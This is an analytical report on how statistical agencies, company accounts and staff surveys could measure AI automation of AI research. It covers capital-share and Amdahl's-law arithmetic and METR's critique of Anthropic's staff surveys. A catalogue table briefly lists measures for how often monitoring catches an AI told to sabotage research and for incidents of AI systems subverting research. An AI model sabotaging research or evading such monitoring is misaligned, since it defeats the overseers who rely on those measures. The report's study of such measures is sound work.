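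Researchers can study the raw answers closely, but their results still have to go through disclosure control. In the United States, they work in secure data centres, and the Census Bureau's handbook for them, *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), describes the review their results must pass before release. The 2026 ban on noise does not cover reports by outside researchers, who can still add noise if they state that their views are their own. A researcher could therefore publish a slightly altered total that the Bureau could not, provided the reviewers agreed that it protected the firms.

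In the European Union, researchers may see data only after the agency has removed direct identifiers such as names. This would give five frontier developers almost no protection, because anyone who knew the industry could recognise each company from its size. Britain requires an approved researcher to be a fit and proper person with a suitable purpose, and a researcher who discloses an answer faces the same criminal penalties as agency staff.

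Of these options, ranges seem the most practical for the Census Bureau, because they need no consent and the 2026 order favours them. But ranges don't help when every firm gives the same yes-or-no answer, so an agency would do better to ask questions with graded answers.

### What a safety regulator cannot learn

Suppose the Census Bureau surveyed five frontier developers and one reported that AI systems now designed and ran nearly all of its experiments, with hardly any human review. The official who read that form could not legally tell a safety regulator, and could go to prison for doing so even if the warning was correct and urgent. The published figure would probably be a range covering all five companies, so the regulator could not use it to work out which one to visit.

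Defenders of the rule would answer that without it the developer would not have reported this. A company that expected its answer to trigger an inspection would have its lawyers write it, and "nearly all" might become "a significant share". Hundepool and colleagues similarly argue that a firm that learns a competitor can work out its figure may refuse to answer next time or, if the survey is compulsory, give inaccurate information. Breaking the promise of confidentiality once could also affect the Bureau's other surveys, since the bakeries and builders that answer them rely on the same law.

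This argument is plausible, but Congress asserted the effect on accuracy without measuring it, and Britain's experience gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large. British departments have been able to pass compulsory returns to one another since 1947, and the country still runs compulsory business surveys. British firms may still answer less candidly than they would under a stricter law, and ministers may have used the power so rarely that firms have forgotten about it.

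The argument also has a weakness, especially for frontier developers. Confidentiality removes one reason to lie but not the others, and a statistical agency does not normally check a company's answers against its records. A developer might exaggerate automation to impress its own executives, or understate it for fear of a leak. When a statement is public, the risk of being caught can encourage accuracy. Anthropic's November statement about its acceleration threshold, for example, was in a securities filing, where a false statement can have serious legal consequences.

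Weakening the confidentiality promise for a handful of companies would do more harm than good, because statisticians could lose the trust of millions of firms, and the regulator could get the same facts directly. CIPSEA already lets a statistical agency collect data for nonstatistical purposes if it keeps them clearly separate from its statistical data and tells the public in advance. A government can instead require reports that regulators may act on. The Census Bureau would need legal authority outside Title 13 to collect such data.

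If a developer also had to tell a regulator what share of its experiments are automated, it would probably give the statistical agency the same carefully prepared number, and promising confidentiality would not get a more candid answer. The confidential survey would be more useful for things companies have no duty to report and might not want regulators or rivals to know, such as how much of their AI-generated research turns out to be wrong.

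## What spending and headcount statistics could show

Companies have to keep accounts and run a payroll, so developers have less room for interpretation when an agency asks about their spending and staff than when it asks how much of their research AI does. The American government has surveyed businesses about their research spending since 1953.

### The survey of business research

The main source of spending and headcount statistics was the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which the Census Bureau ran with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. After the 2024 round, the Annual Business Survey absorbed it.

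Because BERD estimated dollar totals, the Bureau always included companies known to do a lot of research. Staff identified them from past answers, financial databases and research expenses reported to the tax authorities. For 2023 they selected 46,000 of about 1.16 million companies with ten or more employees, and the law required those companies to answer. NCSES reports that 71 percent did, but that they accounted for 94 percent of the research by firms already known to do some. When a large company left a question blank, analysts could often fill it in from its published accounts.

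The Census Bureau's *2024 Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* (2024), or BERD, also avoided relying on one respondent who might not know all the answers. The form took an average of 2 hours and 37 minutes to complete and had separate sections for accountants, research managers and personnel staff.

Since the 2018 round, the survey has asked companies how much of their research concerned AI. For 2023, NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* gives $62.4 billion of AI research that companies paid for themselves and $2.4 billion that others paid for. The total, $64.8 billion, is about 9 percent of the $722 billion businesses spent on research in the United States that year, and 75 percent more than the $37.0 billion for 2022 in NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Earlier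 editions of that table give $28.9 billion for 2021 and $20.6 billion for 2020.

The growth is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Statisticians' adjustments for missing answers make up more than half of each estimate, presumably because many companies that returned the form left the AI question blank. Some companies also stopped reporting spending that did not meet the survey's definition of research, which lowered the 2023 total by an unknown amount.

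For AI research automation, the bigger problem is that the question covers research *about* AI, whether people or AI systems carry it out. A drug company whose AI agents ran all its chemistry experiments could truthfully report no AI research. A frontier developer would report nearly all of its research as AI research, both before and after automating it. The form also excludes routine debugging and adding features to existing programs, so the figures never included some of the engineering that AI took over first.

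### Staff costs without computing costs

BERD also broke research spending down by type of cost. Of the $681 billion that companies paid for domestic research in 2023, salaries and benefits came to $339 billion, stock-based pay to $83 billion, and temporary and leased staff to $28 billion. Together, these staff costs made up about two-thirds of the total.

The form has no line for computing. A developer that rents its computers might enter the bill under "other purchased services" or under leased equipment. One that buys its own chips would report them as depreciation, which spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. If it paid $10 billion for chips and expected them to last five years, only $2 billion a year would appear in its research expense. Two developers with the same computing power could therefore report very different costs.

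The Bureau cannot use these forms to calculate how much developers spend on computing. But it could calculate each developer's staff costs as a share of research spending, because every company that completed the full form supplied both numbers. A steep fall in that share would be worth investigating, though the Bureau might be unable to publish the figure for so few firms.

### Research in the national accounts

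Governments calculate gross domestic product from the national accounts, which treat business research as investment, like a new factory, because the knowledge remains useful for years. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis series, puts this investment at $727 billion for 2023. Software also counts as investment, and chips count as equipment.

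The international standard for these accounts is the System of National Accounts. Its 2025 revision treats AI as a type of computer software and provides for countries to show it separately within that category. It also counts data as an asset that companies can produce. These changes should eventually make it easier to see how much countries invest in AI, but national agencies will need several years to adopt them.

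Spending statistics would not make research automation easier to see. Companies rarely sell their in-house research, so statisticians usually value it at what it cost. If AI halved the cost of a research project, the recorded investment would halve, even though the company had learned just as much. If the company spent the savings on a second project, recorded investment would stay the same while its research output doubled. Statisticians adjust for price changes, but knowledge has no observable market price, so they rely heavily on the prices of inputs such as researchers' time.

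The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey covers companies' revenue, expenses and investment. The Bureau had planned to drop a question about software investment from the 2025 round. In *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked the Bureau to keep a software question and add one on total spending on AI products and services. It also suggested testing questions on AI agents, AI tools for software development, and the cost of developing a company's own models.

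These questions would be useful for most firms, which spend on AI mainly through subscriptions and usage fees. They suit frontier developers less well. The proposed question about a company's own models combines staff time, computing and data in one amount, so nobody could tell from the answer whether computers were replacing people. The question about software tools comes closer to research automation, but Anthropic's accountants would have to put a cost on its engineers' use of Claude. They could reasonably use the price customers pay, the cost of the electricity and chips, or zero.

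### The capital share

Chan and colleagues propose a simple measure of whether AI developers are replacing researchers with computers, the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing cost ÷ total research cost

If AI systems take over work that people used to do, a developer should spend more on running those systems and less on salaries, which would raise the share. Other changes can raise it by the same amount. The table gives figures, in billions of dollars, for an invented developer in one year and in four versions of the next.

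| | Year 1 | Year 2: automation | Year 2: larger training run | Year 2: dearer chips | Year 2: automation and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Staff | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Capital share | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

In the automation case, the developer spends an extra $1 billion on running AI agents and cuts its staff costs by a quarter. In the larger training run case, the staff work as before, but the developer uses 50 percent more computing to train its next model. In the more expensive chips case, the developer uses the same amount of computing as in year 1 but pays 50 percent more for it. The capital share rises from 50 to 60 percent in all three cases, and the accounts for the larger training run and the more expensive chips are identical.

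The last column is perhaps the most worrying for anyone relying on the measure. The developer automates as much work as in the automation column, but the price of computing falls by a third, so the capital share does not change.

If statistical agencies collected data on the amount of computing as well as its cost, they would see that the developer facing higher chip prices had used no more computing than before. They still could not distinguish automation from a larger training run, because both require more computing. Staff costs would help distinguish them in this example, but only because the automating developer cut staff.

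Staff costs can also be misleading. Developers compete hard for researchers, and a bidding war that raised pay would lower the capital share even if automation was increasing. Some companies also grant shares that staff receive only if the company goes public. When it does, the company has to record several years of that cost at once, so its capital share could drop sharply that year without any change in how it did research.

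### Headcount

Chan and colleagues suggest that a fall in the number of researchers would be a sign of automation, but automation could also lead a company to hire more of them. Suppose each research project takes someone ten days of coding and ten days of choosing what to test and checking the results. If AI does the coding, one researcher can finish two projects in the time one used to take. A company that wants the same number of projects then needs half as many researchers. With the same automation, a company that has plenty of promising ideas and spare computers, but too few people to supervise the work, has good reason to hire because it gets twice as much from each new recruit.

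Frontier developers have been growing quickly, so for now they seem more likely to hire than to cut staff. A rising headcount would then reveal little about automation, and a falling one might only mean that a company was running out of money.

The mix of staff might be more informative than the total. BERD counted researchers, technicians and support staff separately, as well as leased workers. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports 2.1 million research employees in 2023, including 1.4 million researchers. But "researchers" includes engineers and managers, so at an AI company, an engineer whose coding is now done by AI would be in the same category as a scientist who decides what to study.

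Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how much performance varies among researchers, using salaries or individual computing budgets as a rough measure. If a few people become far more productive by directing large numbers of AI agents, the gap between them and their colleagues should widen. Companies already have this data, though salaries also reflect how hard rivals tried to hire someone.

### What the computers are doing

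Statistics could also measure how a developer divides its computing power among training models for release, running experiments, serving customers, and running models for its own staff. If AI agents are taking over research, this internal use should grow. A rise from 10 to 25 percent of a developer's research computing in a year would be better evidence of automation than a higher capital share, since neither larger training runs nor more expensive chips would increase the internal share.

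However, internal use could stay small even when AI does most of the research. Suppose an agent uses $200 of computing to design and launch an experiment that costs $50,000 to run. Internal use would account for about 0.4 percent of the total, even though no person had worked on the experiment. A more efficient model could also do the same work with less computing, so internal use might fall while AI's share of the research rose.

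The categories also overlap. Models write training data and grade other models' answers, which a developer could record as either training or internal use. The internal-use figure would also include a recruiter's use of a model to summarise job applications, unless the company separated research staff from everyone else. Developers might sort the same activities differently, and one that changed its sorting rules could create a break in the series without noticing.

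Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate how AI companies divide their computing. Josh You of Epoch AI did this in 2025 and concluded that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Such estimates are useful for broad proportions, but outsiders have very little information about internal use, the category most relevant to automation.

### What company accounts add

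Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, which avoids the confidentiality problem. The most important recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. American companies file this form before their first public sale of shares. The cover of Anthropic's filing lists the company under the code for prepackaged software, so at least one agency has assigned a frontier developer to an industry.

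American accounting rules require a company to report its total research expense, the figure that listed companies were asked to start from in BERD. A listed developer therefore publishes a figure that it also gives the Census Bureau in confidence. Companies also describe their workforce and disclose large purchasing commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion it has raised. These commitments show how much computing the company expects to need.

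The commitments in the filing don't measure research spending, because they concern future computing and the same computers can serve customers or run experiments. Other large numbers in the filing need similar care. Mowshowitz explains that an $80 billion "loss" arose because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors, while its operations brought in cash. The loss was therefore not a sign of heavy research spending.

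Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the effort fails. Investors therefore have a strong reason to want a figure for research automation, but accounting rules do not define one and have not required companies to split research expense between people and computers.

A 2024 rule from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, will require listed companies to show how much of each main expense category is employee pay and how much is depreciation, starting with financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. A listed developer that reports research as its own category will therefore have to publish its staff costs for research, one of the two figures outsiders need to calculate the capital share. The cost of rented computing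 could still be combined with other expenses.

Accounts are less useful for developers that belong to larger companies. For example, Alphabet's research expense covers much more than Google DeepMind. The United States doesn't require private developers to publish accounts.

### What a finance department could supply

A developer's finance department could probably supply some figures quickly, including total research expense, research staff costs, the number of research employees, payments for rented computing and depreciation on its own chips. To calculate the capital share, it would also need a rule for dividing the cost of computers between serving customers at busy times and running experiments at quiet ones. Different rules could change the result by several percentage points, so an agency would have to choose one for all developers.

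Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the capital share and the division of computing relatively straightforward for companies to track. That seems right for headcount and nearly right for the capital share, but optimistic for computing, because the finance department's data centre bill doesn't show what ran there. Only the engineers' logs do, and Chan and colleagues note that companies would have to develop systems to classify the computing.

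All of these figures measure the inputs to research. Two developers could have the same budget, headcount and computing power, even if AI agents at one were finding improvements that its researchers had missed and agents at the other were running thousands of uninformative experiments. Their accounts would look the same until one of them released a much better model.

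## From faster tasks to faster research

To tell two such developers apart, an outsider would need to know which parts of the research AI does and how much that speeds up the research as a whole. Companies publish more about the parts than about the overall speedup, and estimating the speedup from the parts takes some arithmetic and several assumptions.

### The tasks that make up AI research

The stages that Chan and colleagues describe (ideas, experiment design, running experiments, analysis) take very different amounts of time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers described their work in 2024 as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They said hypotheses were quick to come up with but slow to implement, though both steps were crucial.

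AI has advanced furthest in carrying out experiments, the slow part of research. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lagged far behind them in choosing goals. There is less evidence about the idea stage. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

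The private task list that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026 has more than sixty entries, compared with O\*NET's fifteen for research scientists. It groups them into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the customer-facing service stable.

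Epoch AI's researchers then rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up some of the work on a task that a person mostly leads and reviews. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

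Three people compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, and they call its ratings quite subjective. Epoch AI presents it as their view, not the organisation's. They may have missed some tasks, and others could reasonably divide the work more finely. The list also describes how people do research now. An AI system may not need to write a memo summarising its findings, for instance, and if AI systems eventually make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, a list of human tasks would miss that progress entirely.

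Task counts can also be misleading. If AI led thirty of sixty tasks, half the list would be largely automated, but if those tasks had taken up only 15 percent of researchers' time, the effect on the pace of research would be small. The same problem may affect the figure that Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" is also Epoch AI's word for level 4, but 26 percent of tasks and 26 percent of working hours would be very different achievements.

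### Fourteen possible measures

Chan and colleagues' March 2026 catalogue covers more than tasks. It lists 14 measures of four kinds and rates each for feasibility (how easily a company could collect it) and sensitivity (how much harm or embarrassment publishing it might cause).

| Kind | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
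| | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Fall in the computing needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
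| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Incidents of AI systems subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Headcount and spread of researchers' performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
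| | Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | What AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only AI's scores on research tasks and staff views rate high for feasibility and low for sensitivity, but they are also among the least direct measures. Staff views are opinions, and test scores show what AI could do under tidy conditions, while real research has vague goals and messy feedback. Models also soon reach the top of the tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 had already done on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

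Comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it would be stronger evidence, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) had trouble with the tasks developers chose to bring to its trials, which can bias the result if developers hold back the work they least want to do without AI. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay.

Time records measure daily work more directly. Chan and colleagues suggest software that watches a researcher's screen and sorts the activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to the surveillance. A change in company priorities could also affect the figures.

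The list of what AI systems may do without approval would be easy to compile, since any company that uses AI agents must already decide whether they can change production code or start a training run. But practice may differ from the written rules if managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them. Records of AI's part in major decisions would avoid this problem, but they would expose company strategy, and researchers may not want to admit how much of a decision they left to a model.

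Chan and colleagues warn that many of these measures record automation only after it has happened, and that the link between automation and progress may be far from proportional. AI could do nearly all of the work while one human activity, such as choosing research directions, still limited progress. Automating that activity might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures.

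### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, 50 of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, that part takes 5 days. The other 50 days of work are unchanged, so the project takes 55 days. The team's research is 100/55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

In general, let f be the share of the original time that AI affects and s the speed-up on that part. If the original time is 1, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f and the affected part now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speed-up, S:

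S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.5, S cannot exceed 2, because the other 50 days remain even if coding becomes instant. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

| Share of original time affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
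| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

For a team that spends half its time coding, a better coding model soon stops helping much, and using AI in other parts of the job helps more. Raising the automated share of the work from 90 to 95 percent would move a measure of automation by only five points but double the maximum speed-up, which is the pattern Chan and colleagues warn about.

In the formula, f is the share of time spent on the affected work before AI, so using a share from current time records gives the wrong speed-up. In the example, coding now takes 5 days out of 55, or 9 percent. An agency that used 9 percent as f would calculate a speed-up of about 1.1 instead of 1.8. With current shares, the right formula is S = (1 − g) + g × s, where g is the share of time now spent on the affected work. Here, this gives 0.91 + 0.91, or 1.8.

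Checking AI's work takes time too. If the team needs 10 extra days to review the code, the project takes 65 days and the speed-up falls to 1.5. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents wrote.

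### When people change what they work on

The formula assumes researchers do the same work as before, only faster, but people write more code when coding takes less time. A researcher who once spent a week deciding which version of an idea to test might now test five versions. Code can partly replace thinking in this way, so the ceiling of 2 no longer holds.

Suppose a researcher codes ten times faster but still spends 10 of every 20 days coding. In 20 days she now does work that would have taken 110 days by hand, 100 of them coding and 10 on other work, which suggests a speed-up of 5.5. That is too high, because she would never have written most of the extra code by hand, so it was presumably worth less to her than the code she used to write. If she uses her time sensibly, the true gain is between 1.8, which she could get by doing her old work in 11 days instead of 20, and 5.5.

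Estimates based on the work people now do with AI are therefore usually closer to the upper figure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of seven METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and judge how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but they cover only tasks done with Claude Code, including any that the staff would otherwise have skipped. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate the two effects by asking separately about the speed of people's work and its value to them, their team or their leadership.

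Some of the additional work is plainly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not save Anthropic four years of research.

### The rest of the job, and the computers

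If AI also speeds up the work that is not coding, the limit on the overall speed-up rises. In the 100-day project, making the other 50 days of work 1.3 times faster raises the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 2.3, and making that work twice as fast raises it to 3.3.

The hardest part to automate seems to be deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments in real sessions with Claude when a researcher had gone off on a detour. Its staff gave various models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. This judge rated the best model's choice better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But the researchers had chosen badly at these moments, and at 127 others, where the researcher's choice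 was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

Faster researchers also need computers to run their experiments. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research progress depends on researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. With the same computers, doubling everyone's speed would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are a guess. Chan and colleagues cite other work arguing that frontier experiments need thinking and computing together, in which case extra speed might help even less.

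A measure of the speed-up from AI also leaves out growth in computing power, which Kwa estimates is tripling every year. Under the formula, if computing power grew eightfold while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI's help alone would only double the pace.

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code its staff had recently merged into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

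Amdahl's law cannot explain the figure if coding took half of engineers' time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, engineers who could code instantly would finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much useful code. So either extra code can partly substitute for other work, or much of the new code isn't useful.

Kwa's argument, the source of the 2.8-fold gain per researcher that METR published in July, assumes the first. The formula behind it is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a researcher's output is

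Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and code rises by a factor M, output rises by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5 that is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The model assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, so Kwa tried others. The answer hardly moved.

| How well code replaces other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
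|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1, the model above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well (elasticity 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move their time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up can explain the eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel out, but only because the increase happens to be close to eightfold. At other values of M, the degree of substitution would matter more.

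Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and estimated output at 2.3 to 2.7 times the old level, with a central estimate of about 2.5. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, because by Greenblatt's formula even a researcher 2.83 times as productive would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

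The result depends heavily on β, the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. In the simple model, the gain falls below two if β is less than a third. The model also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.2.

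Some of the increase in output may also come from wordier code. In a METR trial in early 2025, the ten developers for whom a comparison was possible wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, a period when AI was already writing most of the code.

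Researchers may also use AI for things that are barely worth having. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate a diagram of all the dependencies in a project, or redo its entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may code more because it has become fun. If the extra code came mainly from people who do not do research, such as product engineers, it would show little about research.

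A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar point in October 2025. The post's guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. A reader objected that this would require a sharp drop in the quality of the code Anthropic's engineers merge, even though good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. Anthropic's account gives the objection some support, since many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. However, well-written code can still be unnecessary.

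Kwa's colleague Nate Rush accepts that a single researcher could plausibly be twice as productive, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one figure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight. Kwa's simple model would then make each researcher about 1.6 times as productive. Progress would be about 1.3 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, compared with roughly 1.7 times on Kwa's central estimate. Rush also questions whom the figure covers, since Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months.

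Kwa agrees that better data could narrow the disagreement, and Anthropic holds most of that data. A sample of its merged code would show how much is padding. Chan and colleagues propose using screen-monitoring software to record how researchers divide their time. Such records from Anthropic would help show how far code can substitute for the rest of the job.

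## What staff surveys inside AI companies have shown

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them, which Chan and colleagues rated among the easiest measures to collect. Anthropic has run such surveys several times and has relied on the answers. In February 2026 it concluded, based mainly on a survey of sixteen staff, that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the job of a junior researcher.

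### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests it ran. By the time of Opus 4.6, most of its automated tests of research ability were no longer informative because the model passed them, so the company surveyed its staff. One of these tests involved making a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, and the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup.

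Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company asked sixteen technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace such a researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model run code, keep notes and work for long stretches). Earlier surveys had gone to the model's heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and maintenance roles, though it acknowledged that people who rarely use a model are poorly placed to judge it.

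Eleven of the sixteen thought replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none of sixteen.

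Statistical agencies use test interviews to find such misunderstandings before they send out a survey. Anthropic found them afterwards, and only by following up with people whose answers pointed to a more capable model. It would not have followed up with someone who answered "unlikely" while picturing a senior researcher's job.

The same staff estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent and a mean of 152 percent. The group is so small that, if only one person gave the top answer, leaving it out would lower the mean to about 115 percent.

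### METR's objections

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, listed the survey among its evidence that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely. According to the report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In May METR published a critique of that part of the report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had shown METR the questionnaire and summaries of its follow-up conversations, which the public had not seen.

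The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent had to tick the same box. If all sixteen had seen an alarming 40 percent chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, the result would still have been none of sixteen. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

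The form also favored a reassuring answer. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's label for a stricter level of safeguards, and its first line said that staff's answers were a main input to deciding whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor, but together they showed respondents which answer the company expected.

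METR was also uneasy about the follow-ups, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR pointed out that the accurate result was therefore fifteen people below 50 percent and one missing answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

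The sample was also small. If 17 percent of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would still have included none of them about one time in twenty, and this sample wasn't random.

METR had two deeper objections. First, its own experiments had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work at all. Second, asking about replacing a researcher misses a case that may matter more, in which AI does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people only choose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even though no researcher had been replaced.

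METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Evidence from public use doesn't exist for models that a company hasn't released, and those are the models for which outsiders depend most on the survey.

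### Four times as productive

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It surveyed eighteen of its staff about the model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the five, but it did not do so.

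Five of eighteen is almost the same proportion as the five of sixteen who first gave such answers about Opus 4.6. Yet Mythos Preview was clearly the stronger researcher, rediscovering four of five key insights in an outside test based on unpublished machine learning work, where Opus 4.6 had found two. Perhaps the models lacked judgement and the ability to manage a vague week-long task, and improvement on tests did little to change that. Staff may also have raised their idea of what a junior researcher does. Chan and colleagues warn that people who grow used to AI tools expect more of them. With samples this small, the similarity could also be chance.

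In a separate poll, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers, which limits the effect of a few very high ones, was about four times. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Anthropic took the figure seriously but argued that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, because testing promising ideas still requires computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace through researchers' productivity would require gains roughly ten times larger than staff reported.

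Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the fourfold figure meant. Anthropic had not published the question or indicated how long people spent on it. The post distinguishes several things that staff might have had in mind:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off
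- how many times more staff the company would need without AI
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does

An answer of "four times" means different things depending on how the survey question is worded. An answer about last week's work, for instance, includes work that nobody would have done by hand. Quadrupling the staff is worth less than having everyone work four times as fast, since four people can't think through one experiment in a quarter of the time.

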